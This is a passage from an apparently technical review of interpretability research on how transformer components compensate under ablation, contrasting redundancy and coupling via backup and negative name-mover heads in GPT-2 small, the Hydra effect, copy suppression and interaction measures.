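Saturation can also come from the experimenter's choice of measure. Suppose two independent heads each add 5 logits to the correct name's margin over the only other candidate. Removing either head lowers the margin from 10 to 5, and removing both lowers it to 0, so the joint damage is exactly the sum of the individual damages. But the probability of the correct name falls from 0.99995 to 0.993 when one head is removed, and to 0.5 when both are. The damages are then about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.5, which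 look almost like those of the duplicates. An experiment that reports only accuracy or probability can therefore make two heads look redundant when their effects simply add.

In the Mary-and-John experiments, the difference between two logits barely falls when researchers remove the name movers. Later components or the scale must therefore have changed in response, so passive copies alone can't explain the result.

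### More than two parts

With more than two components, comparing a joint ablation with the sum of single ones leaves out most of the structure. Let $D(M)$ be the damage from ablating a set $M$ of components together. Gong and colleagues use a standard expansion of this damage into contributions from every subset:

$$D(M) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq M} I_T, \qquad I_T = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |A|} D(A).$$

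For a single component, $I_T$ is the damage from ablating it alone. For a pair, it is the familiar difference $D(\{i,j\}) - D(\{i\}) - D(\{j\})$. For three components, it is whatever the single and pairwise terms leave unexplained:

$$I_{ijk} = D(\{i,j,k\}) - D(\{i,j\}) - D(\{i,k\}) - D(\{j,k\}) + D(\{i\}) + D(\{j\}) + D(\{k\}).$$

The higher terms matter especially for redundancy. If there are three copies instead of two, with $y = \max(x, b, c)$ and all three at 1, removing any one or two of them has no effect, but removing all three lowers $y$ by 1. All the single-part and pairwise terms are zero, so an experimenter who tested only single parts and pairs would conclude that these parts neither matter nor interact.

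The number of terms grows quickly with the number of components. The three name movers and eight backup heads in GPT-2 small have 2,047 terms: 11 single, 55 pairwise and 1,981 of higher order. Gong and colleagues avoid calculating them all by measuring a head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers. The growth in the effect is exactly the sum of all the terms that link that head to one or more of the name movers. They also prove that the second measurement is sometimes necessary, because a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component. However, the sum doesn't separate the individual terms, so it can show that a head's importance depends on the name movers without showing how.

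In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit on pairwise scores. Their example is a three-way XOR, a function of three random bits that gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. To remove a bit, they replace it with a random one. Knowing one or two of the bits doesn't help predict the result, but all three together determine it.

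Researchers often summarise such interactions with one signed number per pair, and call the pair synergistic if the number is positive and redundant if it is negative. Aghilar and colleagues show that the standard scores of this kind fail on the XOR. Some, such as the Shapley-Taylor index, give zero for every pair, so they don't show the interaction at all. Others, such as the Shapley interaction index, spread the three-way effect over the pairs, giving each plus or minus ¼ depending on the input.

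They propose replacing the single number with three for each component, based on the gain, or how much restoring the component reduces the error, when different sets of other components are present. The unique part $U$ is the smallest gain. The redundant part $R$ is the gain with no others present, minus $U$. The synergistic part $S$ is the largest gain, minus the gain with no others present. For each bit of the XOR, $U = 0$, $R = 0$ and $S = ½$.

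Aghilar and colleagues say that the theorem is about this example and does not prove a general impossibility. A simpler argument applies more broadly. If a pair of parts is redundant in one context and synergistic in another, a score averaged over contexts can be zero, as it would be for two parts that never interact.

Their three numbers don't distinguish redundancy from strong coupling either, because they come from the same table of ablation results. Duplicates and an inhibited backup both get $U = 0$, $R = 1$ and $S = 0$ for each part. In the counterweight circuit, $x$ and $n$ both get $R = 0.7$, although neither could replace the other. So a high redundancy score can mean that one component opposes another.

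Something like this seems to happen in their test on GPT-2 small. They took ten heads from the Mary-and-John task and measured the model's score with every combination of them kept or ablated, 1,024 in all, for five sets of prompts. Several results agree with what researchers already knew about the circuit. One head detects repeated tokens, and another finds what followed an earlier occurrence. Either can signal that "John" has come up twice, and the pair scored 0.226 for redundancy and zero for synergy. Heads that work in sequence showed the opposite pattern. The head that finds earlier occurrences, paired with the heads that suppress the repeated name, averaged 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy.

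The results for the name movers are less clear. The three name-mover pairs have a synergy of 0.272 and a redundancy of 0.165, although the paper describes pairs of heads with the same role as dominated by redundancy. In a larger run with 26 heads and a fourth name mover, synergy was 0.203 and redundancy was 0.236. Both can be high at once because each is the largest value found in any combination of the other heads.

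In that larger run, the two highest redundancy scores for individual heads, 3.07 and 2.70, belonged to the negative name movers, which lower the score of the correct name in the intact model. The six heads labelled as backups scored between 0.02 and 0.19. They probably scored low partly because the calculation starts from each head's gain when the other 25 are all ablated. A backup head then gets no signal from earlier heads about which name to copy, so it can't help even if it would in a less damaged model.

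### One word for opposite results

Researchers also disagree about whether joint damage above or below the sum of the separate damages indicates redundancy. In the toy circuits, joint damage is above the sum for duplicates and backups and below it for gates. Aghilar and colleagues follow this convention, as do Gong and colleagues, who found that removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times the damage of removing them separately. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls it "the signature of redundancy" when removing a whole group of heads destroys far more of an ability than the separate removals of its parts add up to.

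Other papers use "redundancy" for the opposite result. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions, and calls a pair of heads redundant if removing both does less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. For its most "redundant" pair, that sum was 2.244, but removing both did only 0.732 of damage. At least one of the heads must have done 1.12 or more when removed alone, so removing the other as well undid part of the damage. If one head had been a spare for the other, removing the second would have increased the damage. The two heads are in the same layer and can't influence each other, so the effect must come from how later parts of the model combine their outputs.

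*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), removed six attention heads together. The joint effect was 0.17 to 0.24 times the sum of the effects of removing each head alone, and the study concludes that the heads compensate for one another almost entirely. But if all six heads were necessary, removing any one would do the full damage and removing all six would do no more. The ratio would then be one sixth, or about 0.17, which is the bottom of the reported range.

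The same study found ratios of 1.27 to 1.48 for its top ten heads on two kinds of input, and attributed them to dependencies between heads. It measured effects by KL divergence, which describes how far the predicted probabilities move and, for small changes, grows with the square of the change in the logits. If removing each of two heads changed the logits in the same way and the changes simply added, removing both would give four times the divergence of removing one, and so a ratio of 2. A ratio above 1 on this measure therefore doesn't require any dependence between the heads.

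### A test case: the single-cell model

The most ambitious claim based on joint damage smaller than the sum of the separate damages comes from a model of cells rather than language. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. The ablated components were features, learned directions in the residual stream that often correspond to a biological process such as cell division. Kendiukhov chose eight groups of three features, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11. Seven of the groups came from a single biological pathway. For each group, Kendiukhov ablated every combination of the three features and measured the change in features at layer 17 across 200 cells.

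Removing two features together had a median effect of 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects. For three features in the same pathway, the ratio averaged 0.59. Of 5,000 cases, 94.1% fell below the sum and only seven exceeded it. Kendiukhov concludes that each feature carries a redundant copy of its pathway's information, and that redundancy deepens as more features are removed.

Removing the third feature did almost no further damage once the other two were gone, as one would expect if it depended on them and had already lost its input. If the three were spare copies, removing the last one should have done the most damage.

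A serial chain can produce these figures. If each feature passed its entire signal through the next, removing two would do no more damage than removing one, and the ratios would be 0.5 for pairs and 0.33 for triples. A partial chain gives higher ratios. Suppose all single effects are equal and the circuit is linear. A pairwise ratio of 0.74 then means that 52% of the earlier feature's effect passes through the later one. If the portions that pass through the layer-5 and layer-11 features overlap only by chance, the three-way ratio is

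$$\frac{1 + 0.48 + 0.48^2}{3} = 0.57,$$

close to the reported 0.59.

The design makes such chains possible, because each group takes its features from successive depths. A companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), also reports such chains. In one, a DNA-damage feature at layer 0 drives another at layer 5, which in turn drives a cell-division feature at layer 17. In the paper's main set of Geneformer experiments, ablating a feature lowered the downstream feature in 80.1% of the significant links. Kendiukhov interprets this as evidence that features carry necessary rather than redundant information. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with massive redundancy in the same model.

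There is a more basic problem with the ratio. It doesn't compare average changes directly but a statistic called Cohen's $d$, which divides an average change by a standard deviation. The companion paper calls the denominator a pooled standard deviation, but the procedure it describes stores only the mean and variance of the changes themselves. If the denominator is the standard deviation of those changes, two features with equal, independent and exactly additive effects double the average but multiply the standard deviation by $\sqrt{2}$. The ratio is then

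$$\frac{2/\sqrt{2}}{2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71,$$

and for three features it is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. These are within 0.03 of the reported 0.74 and 0.59, although the features in this calculation don't interact at all. If the denominator is instead the spread of the features' ordinary activity, additive effects would give a ratio near 1 and the shortfall would be real.

If the shortfall came from copies of the same pathway's information, it should have been smaller in the one group that mixed two pathways. That group's three-way ratio was 0.556, slightly lower than the average within a pathway. This is another reason to doubt the explanation, though one group is too few to rule it out. Reporting the ratio of plain average changes would show whether there is a shortfall to explain. Ablating the layer-0 feature while freezing the features at layers 5 and 11 would then show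 how much of its effect passes through them.

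## Do the backup heads in GPT-2 small duplicate the heads they replace?

The backup heads in GPT-2 small mostly don't duplicate the name movers they replace. The evidence comes from the Mary-and-John task, the only behaviour with a documented list of backups to test against. Some heads do copy "Mary" much as the name movers do, but in the most detailed measurements, most of these heads hardly change when researchers ablate the name movers. The heads that change most do something else in the intact model, and one of them favours the wrong name.

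### How Wang and colleagues found the backups

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backward from the output. To find the heads that act on the output directly, they used path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names, held every other head at its original output, and measured the change in the margin (the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John"). Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the margin most (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero). These three heads are the name movers. On average they place 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", and tests of their weights showed that they copy names in general. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues called negative name movers, also attend to names but lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

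They then applied the same method to the name movers' inputs, and to the inputs of those inputs. Some early heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Four S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the name movers' attention to "John".

Each type of head had several members, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. This barely lowered the margin. When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, heads that had contributed slightly before became the main contributors. They kept eight that belonged to no other group and affected the margin by more than 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary. A head therefore qualified as a backup by how much it contributed after the damage, whether or not its contribution had grown.

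The eight backup heads behave in several different ways. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to "John" and promotes it. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and suppresses that name.

Two of the backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, receive no input from the name movers, because they run in parallel with 9.6 and 9.9 and before 10.0. Removing the name movers therefore leaves the outputs of these two heads unchanged, and only the final normalisation can make their direct contributions look larger. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to 9.6 and 9.9, and the two in layer 11 can respond to all three name movers.

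Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. If so, training would have favoured duplicate heads, which would support the redundancy reading. However, McGrath and colleagues found compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. Wang and colleagues also thought that training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts. They considered redundancy more likely within a single narrow task, since two heads might do the same thing in sentences about Mary and John but different things elsewhere.

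### Testing whether a head matters more after the damage

Gong and colleagues tested for growth directly, by comparing each head's ablation effect with and without the name movers. Let $\delta_u$ be the change in all the logits when head $u$ is ablated in the intact model, and $\delta_{u|S}$ the further change when the set $S$ of name movers is already gone. The head's score is

$$\mathrm{growth}_u = E(\delta_{u|S}) - E(\delta_u).$$

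Here $E$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts. Each token is weighted by its probability under the intact model, so very unlikely tokens count for little. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the prediction or affect $E$.

Their proof that a fully dormant backup can pass for an irrelevant head uses a model in which the output moves along some direction $w$ by the amount

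$$q + (1-q)\,a_b,$$

where $q$ is 1 when the name movers are present and 0 when they are gone, and $a_b$ is the backup's activation, which is 1. With $q = 1$ the amount is 1 whatever $a_b$ is, so ablating the backup does nothing and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is zero. A head that is connected to nothing gives the same readings. With $q = 0$ the amount is $a_b$, and the output now depends entirely on the backup.

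The expression multiplies out to $q + a_b - q\,a_b$, the rule for the smooth version of the duplicates circuit. In the proof, the backup's activation is 1 both before and after the name movers are removed, and a later step starts to depend on it. Freezing such a head would therefore have no effect. The proof is valid, but the heads in GPT-2 behave differently.

On 96 prompts, repeated with four random seeds, the score separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the heads by their ablation effect in the intact model gave 0.603, and ranking them by their effect after removing the name movers gave 0.758. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing the effects in the two states.

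The backups might respond to any damage. To check, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and size of the change to the output. Removing these sets instead gave an AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The growth therefore depends on which heads are removed. This is expected under both readings, since a spare for the name movers and a head that opposes them would each respond to the name movers in particular.

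The score is less successful at the top of the ranking. Only four of the eight backups are among its top eight heads, and about six are in its top 20. It also measures effects on every token, and for each backup less than 1% of the effect lay along the difference between "Mary" and "John". A head with a high score influences the prediction more after the damage, but it may not restore the margin.

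An experimenter who knows what name movers do can find the backups without removing anything. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary", the correct name, identifies the backups with an AUC of 0.96. While the name movers are intact, the backups give that name 0.19 of their attention on average, compared with 0.03 for other heads.

### Where the lost contribution comes back

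Gong and colleagues also added up each group of heads' direct contribution to the margin before and after setting the name movers' outputs to zero. The row for everything else is calculated by subtraction.

| Part of the model | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
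| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The backups' contribution roughly triples, which makes up for a little under half of what the name movers supplied. The other 133 heads make up for slightly more. Much of their share probably comes from the two negative name movers, which have less to suppress once the name movers stop writing "Mary". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the compensation on this task to these two heads and reports that the backups use a different mechanism.

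The table also shows that the backups are active in the intact model, where they contribute 0.57, or 22% of the whole margin. Head 10.6, which Gong and colleagues describe as a dormant backup, already gives "Mary" 0.29 of its attention there. It contributes 0.07 to the margin before the name movers are removed and 0.21 afterwards. The backups therefore do a small share of the job all the time and a larger share when the name movers are gone. Their output vectors are only about 15% longer after the removal, so most of the threefold rise must come from a change in what they write, apart from any effect of the final normalisation.

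Ablating heads together gives a similar result. The losses from removing the three name movers and eight backups separately add up to 0.67, but removing all eleven together causes a loss of 1.30. Removing the backups as a group causes a loss of 0.30 when the name movers are present. When the name movers have already been removed, it adds 1.02 to the loss.

Even then, about half of the margin remains, and the model still prefers "Mary" on 71% of prompts. In the intact model the eleven heads contribute 3.09 directly, but removing them all lowers the margin by only 1.30, so other parts of the model make up the difference of 1.79, which is more than the backups ever supplied. If backups were the main reason that GPT-2 can still do the task without its name movers, removing both groups should have lowered the margin far more.

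When Gong and colleagues froze the eight backups after removing the name movers, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Freezing passive duplicates would not have changed the margin, so the backups do respond to the removal, and their response supports the answer. Freezing prevented a rise of about 1.11 in the backups' direct contribution but lowered the margin by only half as much, which suggests that something else also made up for part of that loss.

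Freezing other sets of eight heads lowered the margin more. One set, chosen by a gradient method, contained none of the documented backups and lowered it by 1.36. Another, chosen because its heads were active on the same prompts as the name movers, contained three backups and lowered it by 1.97. Gong and colleagues argue from these figures against using the size of the loss to identify backups. A set that included a negative name mover would produce a larger loss, since the frozen head would keep suppressing "Mary" at full strength. Whatever the explanation, much of the response that keeps the margin up happens outside the eight documented backups.

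Gong and colleagues also compared their score with the loss from freezing each head on its own. The rank correlation was weak, at about 0.20 with the name movers removed and 0.12 on average over four types of removed heads. Growth in ablation effect is evidently not the same as compensation, even on the task where the score recovers the documented list so well.

### Why swapping a head's output in the other direction gives another answer

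An experimenter can copy a head's output between two prompts in either direction. In noising, or resample ablation, the model runs on the Mary-and-John prompt with the head's output replaced by its output on a reference prompt that has the same form and different names. This shows how much the model loses without the head's usual output. In denoising, the model runs on the reference prompt with the head's output from the Mary-and-John prompt. This shows how much of the answer that output can produce by itself.

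One might expect the two numbers to agree. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that they measure different quantities. Write $Y(p, h)$ for the margin when the model runs on prompt $p$ and the head's output comes from prompt $h$, with $c$ for the Mary-and-John prompt and $r$ for the reference. Then

$$\text{noising} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,r), \qquad \text{denoising} = Y(r,c) - Y(r,r),$$

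and noising minus denoising is the interaction between the head and everything that bypasses it. If the interaction is zero, the head has the same effect whatever the rest of the model is doing.

Noising and denoising can rank the same head very differently. Head 5.5, one of the heads that detect the repeated name, has an effect of 1.08 under noising but only 0.02 under denoising. Its output doesn't help on a prompt that doesn't engage the rest of the circuit. Name mover 9.9 shows the reverse, with an effect of 2.58 under denoising and 0.29 under noising. It can produce the answer almost on its own, but the model performs nearly as well without it.

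Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction equals

$$\delta_h^{\top}\, \bar H\, \delta_{\text{rest}},$$

where $\delta_h$ is the difference in the head's output between the two prompts, $\delta_{\text{rest}}$ is the difference in the rest of the residual stream at that point, and $\bar H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the margin with respect to the stream. Its size is therefore at most the product of the two distances and the largest curvature in the region between the prompts. If the later layers respond along a straight line, the curvature is zero and so is the interaction, however far apart the prompts are.

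The measurements fit this. When the reference prompt only swaps the two names, noising and denoising rank GPT-2 small's heads very similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. When it has three unrelated names, the correlation falls to 0.51. In GPT-2 medium it is 0.15.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also examined 129 small transformers that the program Tracr compiled from explicit code. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of the 129, the interaction was practically zero for every component. These networks are closer to Simon's ideal than trained ones because their designers kept the parts separate.

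Vaidyanathan and colleagues call a negative interaction like that of 9.9 "backup compensation", but a counterweight can also produce one. Let $g$ be 1 if "Mary" appears in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and let $x$ be the name mover's contribution. A backup that copies "Mary" when the name mover fails adds $g(1-x)$. A counterweight that suppresses "Mary" in proportion to $x$ adds $-0.7gx$. Neither can act on the reference prompt, which doesn't contain "Mary", so restoring the name mover there gives its full effect of 1. On the original prompt, removing the name mover lowers the total contribution by 0 with the backup and 0.3 with the counterweight. The interaction is therefore −1 with the backup and −0.7 with the counterweight. The negative sign shows that something offsets the loss of the name mover, but not whether it is a backup or a counterweight.

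The results for name mover 9.6 are harder to explain with spare heads. Its output adds 1.09 to the margin under denoising, but removing it from the intact model raises the margin by 0.47. A spare that took over its job would return the margin to about its original level. The rest of the model instead overcompensates, as expected if 9.6 normally triggers opposing effects larger than its own contribution. A harmful effect of the head, separate from its copying, might also explain the result.

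### The eight heads one at a time

To find out which backups respond to the name movers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated each of the eight backups and measured how much margin was lost, both with the three name movers present and with all three ablated. They used 1,000 prompts and took every replacement activation from a prompt with three unrelated names. A negative number means the margin improves without the head.

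| Head | Behaviour in the intact model | Loss, name movers present | Loss, name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.1 | like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| 10.10 | like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | copies both names | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
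| 11.9 | copies both names | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| 11.2 | promotes "John" | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |
| 9.7 | writes against "John" | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers change by less than 0.02 when the name movers are removed. This is expected for head 9.0, which can't receive the name movers' output. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 could respond to two of the name movers, but their importance stays about the same. Under denoising, each can push the margin toward "Mary" by itself, by 0.26 and 0.48 respectively. They are duplicates in a fairly plain sense, since they do a smaller version of the name movers' job alongside them and continue at the same level without them.

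Most of the growth comes from heads that don't resemble name movers. The changes in the last column add up to about 1.06, and head 11.2 accounts for 56% of that. It works against the correct answer in the intact model but supports it when the name movers are removed. Head 10.2 adds another 25%. The four name-mover-like heads together add 10%, nearly all from 10.6. These shares are only a rough guide because single-head effects don't simply add up, but among these eight heads, resemblance to a name mover is a poor predictor of which heads compensate for its removal.

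The weights offer some support for this division. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) measures how much the directions that one head writes to overlap with those that another reads. S-inhibition head 8.10 has strong links to the queries of name mover 9.6 and backups 10.1 and 10.6. These three heads thus receive the same signal about where to attend, so they can attend to the same place without depending on each other's output. Another of the strongest links runs from name mover 10.0 to the queries of 11.2, the backup that changes most. The model may not use this link on this task, but a name mover could redirect 11.2's attention directly through it.

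### How much of the disagreement comes from the methods?

The two studies largely agree about the backup heads as a group. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' direct contribution rises by 1.11. The single-head changes that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured are a different quantity, but they add up to a similar figure. Both studies report growth in head 10.6. They disagree about whether the backups act as spare name movers. The group total doesn't resolve this, because one or two unusual heads could produce most of it.

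The choice of measure probably matters most. Gong and colleagues report the backups' growing contribution as a direct effect, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues report total effects. The two kinds of measure differ even within Gong and colleagues' data, where the direct contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68 but the sum of the losses from ablating them one at a time rises only from 0.37 to 0.82. Head 10.10 might therefore write more strongly toward "Mary" after the damage without becoming more important, if the heads in layer 11 offset the increase. This is quite possible, since one of those heads is a negative name mover.

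The measures also differ in how they count a change of sign. When the effect of ablating head 11.2 changes from raising the margin by 0.36 to lowering it by 0.24, Vaidyanathan and colleagues count the full change of 0.60. Gong and colleagues' score compares only the sizes of the two effects, so if it were applied to the margin alone, it would show a decrease.

The replacement vector could also matter. Zero ablation removes the general signal that a name should come next, while outputs from three-name prompts keep it. Suppose heads 10.1 and 10.10 contribute less whenever that signal is present, much like the "task done" signal that Rushing and Nanda speculate about. They would then respond to zero ablation but not to the resampled output, and both studies' findings about them would be correct.

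Two results count against this explanation but don't rule it out. Wang and colleagues, whose averages also keep that signal, still found name-mover-like heads among the main contributors after the damage. But they measured direct effects and didn't require growth, so they would have found the same thing if those heads had contributed steadily throughout. Gong and colleagues also tried other replacements, and their AUC stayed between 0.96 and 0.97. But they repeated only the ranking, not the freezing test or the count of direct contributions, and they drew these replacements from other Mary-and-John prompts. A proper comparison would need direct and total effects for each of the eight heads under both replacements, and neither study reports these.

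### Redundancy, coupling and the edge of the circuit

GPT-2 small does have more than one head that can write "Mary", as the redundancy reading holds. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 do so, and on the evidence so far they depend little on the name movers. Such loosely connected duplicates keep part of the answer in place after an ablation, but they don't produce compensation, which requires some contribution to change. Redundancy can explain compensation only through heads such as 10.6, which resembles a name mover and contributes more when the name movers are removed. Head 10.6 is the best candidate for a true spare, though the increase in its contribution is modest.

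Most of the measured change fits coupling better than redundancy. Head 11.2's behavior depends so heavily on the name movers that describing it alone would be misleading, because "promotes John" is accurate in the intact model but wrong in the damaged one. Gong and colleagues' freezing result also shows coupling, since freezing can matter only if the backups' outputs change. It doesn't show whether the name movers normally suppress the backups or the backups have a fixed response to what the name movers write. Ahmad and colleagues believe the response is fixed, because seven of the ten heads they could test on this task respond linearly.

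Near-decomposability could still hold if the name movers, backups and negative name movers are treated as one subsystem, provided that it depends little on heads outside it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested a larger boundary, the one around all 26 heads of the circuit. Ablating the 118 heads outside it lowers the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated. If the links across the boundary were weak, the two effects would be roughly the same. Instead they differ by 2.52, about half of the 4.75 that the circuit itself contributes to the margin.

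That comparison somewhat understates the circuit's role. When every head carries information from a prompt with other names, the model has little basis for favouring either "Mary" or "John", so the margin has to end up near zero. Removing the circuit alone had pushed the margin below zero, which means the remaining heads favour "John" without it, and removing those heads too brought the margin back. In the intact model, the circuit therefore also overcomes a preference that the rest of the network would otherwise have, and an account of the 26 heads alone would leave that out.

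## Does something step in, or does something stop pushing back?

Compensation can come from three sources. A later component may add more to the answer than before, a later component may subtract less, or the final normalisation may scale up whatever remains. All three can produce the same drop in the answer's logit. In the earlier example, ablating a head that supplies 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2. Either a spare or a counterweight could explain this. If the logit was originally 15.5, normalisation alone could also explain it, by multiplying the remaining 15 by 1.02 while every other component writes exactly what it wrote before.

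The redundancy reading predicts that a spare part adds more after a removal, while the coupling reading predicts that an opposing part subtracts less. Rescaling doesn't fit either reading very well. Much of the research since 2023 has in effect sorted compensation into these three sources, and the answer has tended to change as researchers looked at smaller parts of the model.

### The Hydra effect

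McGrath and colleagues measured how much each attention and MLP layer of the Chinchilla model contributed to the logit of the model's top answer, then replaced the output of one attention layer and measured again. In the examples they show, such as one where they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 then contributed much more, and the other attention layers barely changed. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the top answer's logit, an effect the paper calls erasure, and after the ablation these layers lowered it less.

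Two toy circuits illustrate the difference, one with a backup for a component and one with a counterweight that cancels everything the component writes. Ablating the component leaves the output of both circuits unchanged, but in the circuit with the counterweight, the component's contribution wasn't reaching the output even before the ablation.

Extending the measurement to every layer and all 1,209 prompts showed that the results depended on depth. Ablating an early layer did a lot of damage even though the layer had almost no direct effect. Ablating a very late layer removed its direct effect and little else, since few layers follow it. Compensation tracked the direct effect closely only in the layers between these extremes. The fit was tightest at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts. That figure measures how predictable the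 compensation was, not the share of the loss that the model restored, which was about 70% in the middle layers. If later layers had restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt, the direct effect would have explained 100% of the variance.

Changes in attention made up much more of the response after ablations in earlier layers than in later ones. By layer 22, changes in the MLP layers predicted the response better than changes in attention did, and at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP layers erasing less. So in the study that named the Hydra effect, the most regular compensation involved hardly any other components taking over the ablated layer's work.

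The growth of attention layer 20 is also ambiguous, because whole-layer measurements can't distinguish between two possible causes. A layer's contribution to the answer is the sum of its heads' contributions, so it rises if one head adds more or if another head's negative contribution shrinks.

McGrath and colleagues inferred from the localised response that layers are loosely coupled. This inference is weaker than it seems, because a layer can have only a few links, all of them strong. If layer 20 makes up much of what layer 18 supplied, those two layers belong in the same block of Simon's matrix, however little the rest react. The model could still be nearly decomposable, but its subsystems would be groups of layers. The claim is also based on attention layers, while many MLP layers did change. It considers only the direction in the residual stream that raises the top answer, so a layer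 whose output changed in every other direction would have looked unaffected. The early layers suggest stronger coupling, since they have almost no direct effect and nearly all the damage from ablating them must therefore pass through later components that depend on them.

### A head that suppresses what the model is about to repeat

McDougall and colleagues found that one opposing component, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, performs what they call copy suppression. The head is one of the two negative name movers from the Mary-and-John task, but its function is more general. In "All's fair in love and ...", earlier components tend to predict another "love". The head attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

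Few language model components have been described as completely as this head, and much of their evidence comes from the weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how attending to it would change every token's logit. In 84.7% of cases, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. They also calculated which earlier token the head would attend to if the stream predicted a given token, and in 95.7% of cases it was that same token. When they ablated everything the head does on ordinary web text except this mechanism, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

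A head like this produces compensation automatically, because it attends to "Mary" less and subtracts less once the name movers are gone. McDougall and colleagues calculated their figure of 39% for heads 10.7 and 11.10 by dividing the rise in the two heads' direct effects by the total change over all later heads. That total leaves out MLP layers and normalisation, so 39% is a share of the change in the later heads only. It is still a large share for two components that work against the correct answer.

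Judging by the weights, when the name movers push toward a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it more. Whether a head steps in or stops pushing back depends on whether the name movers raise or lower its attention to the name, and on whether the head then promotes or suppresses that name.

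It isn't clear what the backups respond to. McDougall and colleagues took the changes reaching the later heads' queries and removed only the direction in the stream that raises the logit of "Mary". Most backups behaved much as before, so something else in the name movers' output must control them. Even the negative heads depend only partly on that direction.

The suppressors also include a small case of real redundancy. Head 11.10 can suppress the same tokens as head 10.7, but it usually has less to suppress because a token that 10.7 has already suppressed is no longer a strong prediction. McDougall and colleagues hid 10.7's output from later components while leaving its direct effect on the answer in place. The model's loss rose, and about half of the rise came through 11.10, which was now suppressing tokens a second time. Another measure of damage, how far the predictions moved, hardly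 changed. So 11.10 is a spare for 10.7, and it can work as one only because it responds to 10.7's output.

### Single heads on ordinary text

The two studies from 2023 left it unclear how general compensation is, since one ablated whole layers on factual prompts and the other focused on names. Rushing and Nanda therefore replaced the output of single heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its training text, and repeated the experiment on other models. Each head matters on only a few tokens, so they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They found compensation for many heads in the later layers.

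The compensation was usually incomplete. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head raised the correct answer's logit. For one head in Pythia-410M with sizeable direct effects, those effects had no clear relation to the damage from ablating it. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no rule of the form "later layers restore 70% of what a late head supplies" can be right. McGrath and colleagues' figure is an average for layers of one model on one kind of prompt.

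Rushing and Nanda split the compensation for each head into three parts: changes in the direct effects of later heads, changes in the direct effects of later MLP layers, and rescaling. They calculated rescaling as the compensation that the other two left unexplained. McGrath and colleagues had counted only the first two, but these could not explain the compensation that Rushing and Nanda found even for last-layer heads in Pythia models.

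### What rescaling contributes

When only the normalisation follows a head, no other component can change its output, so the scale term is all that remains of the general formula for compensation. In terms of the answer's logit in the intact model and the change in the head's direct effect, it becomes

$$\text{compensation} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\left(\mathrm{logit} + \Delta\mathrm{DE}\right).$$

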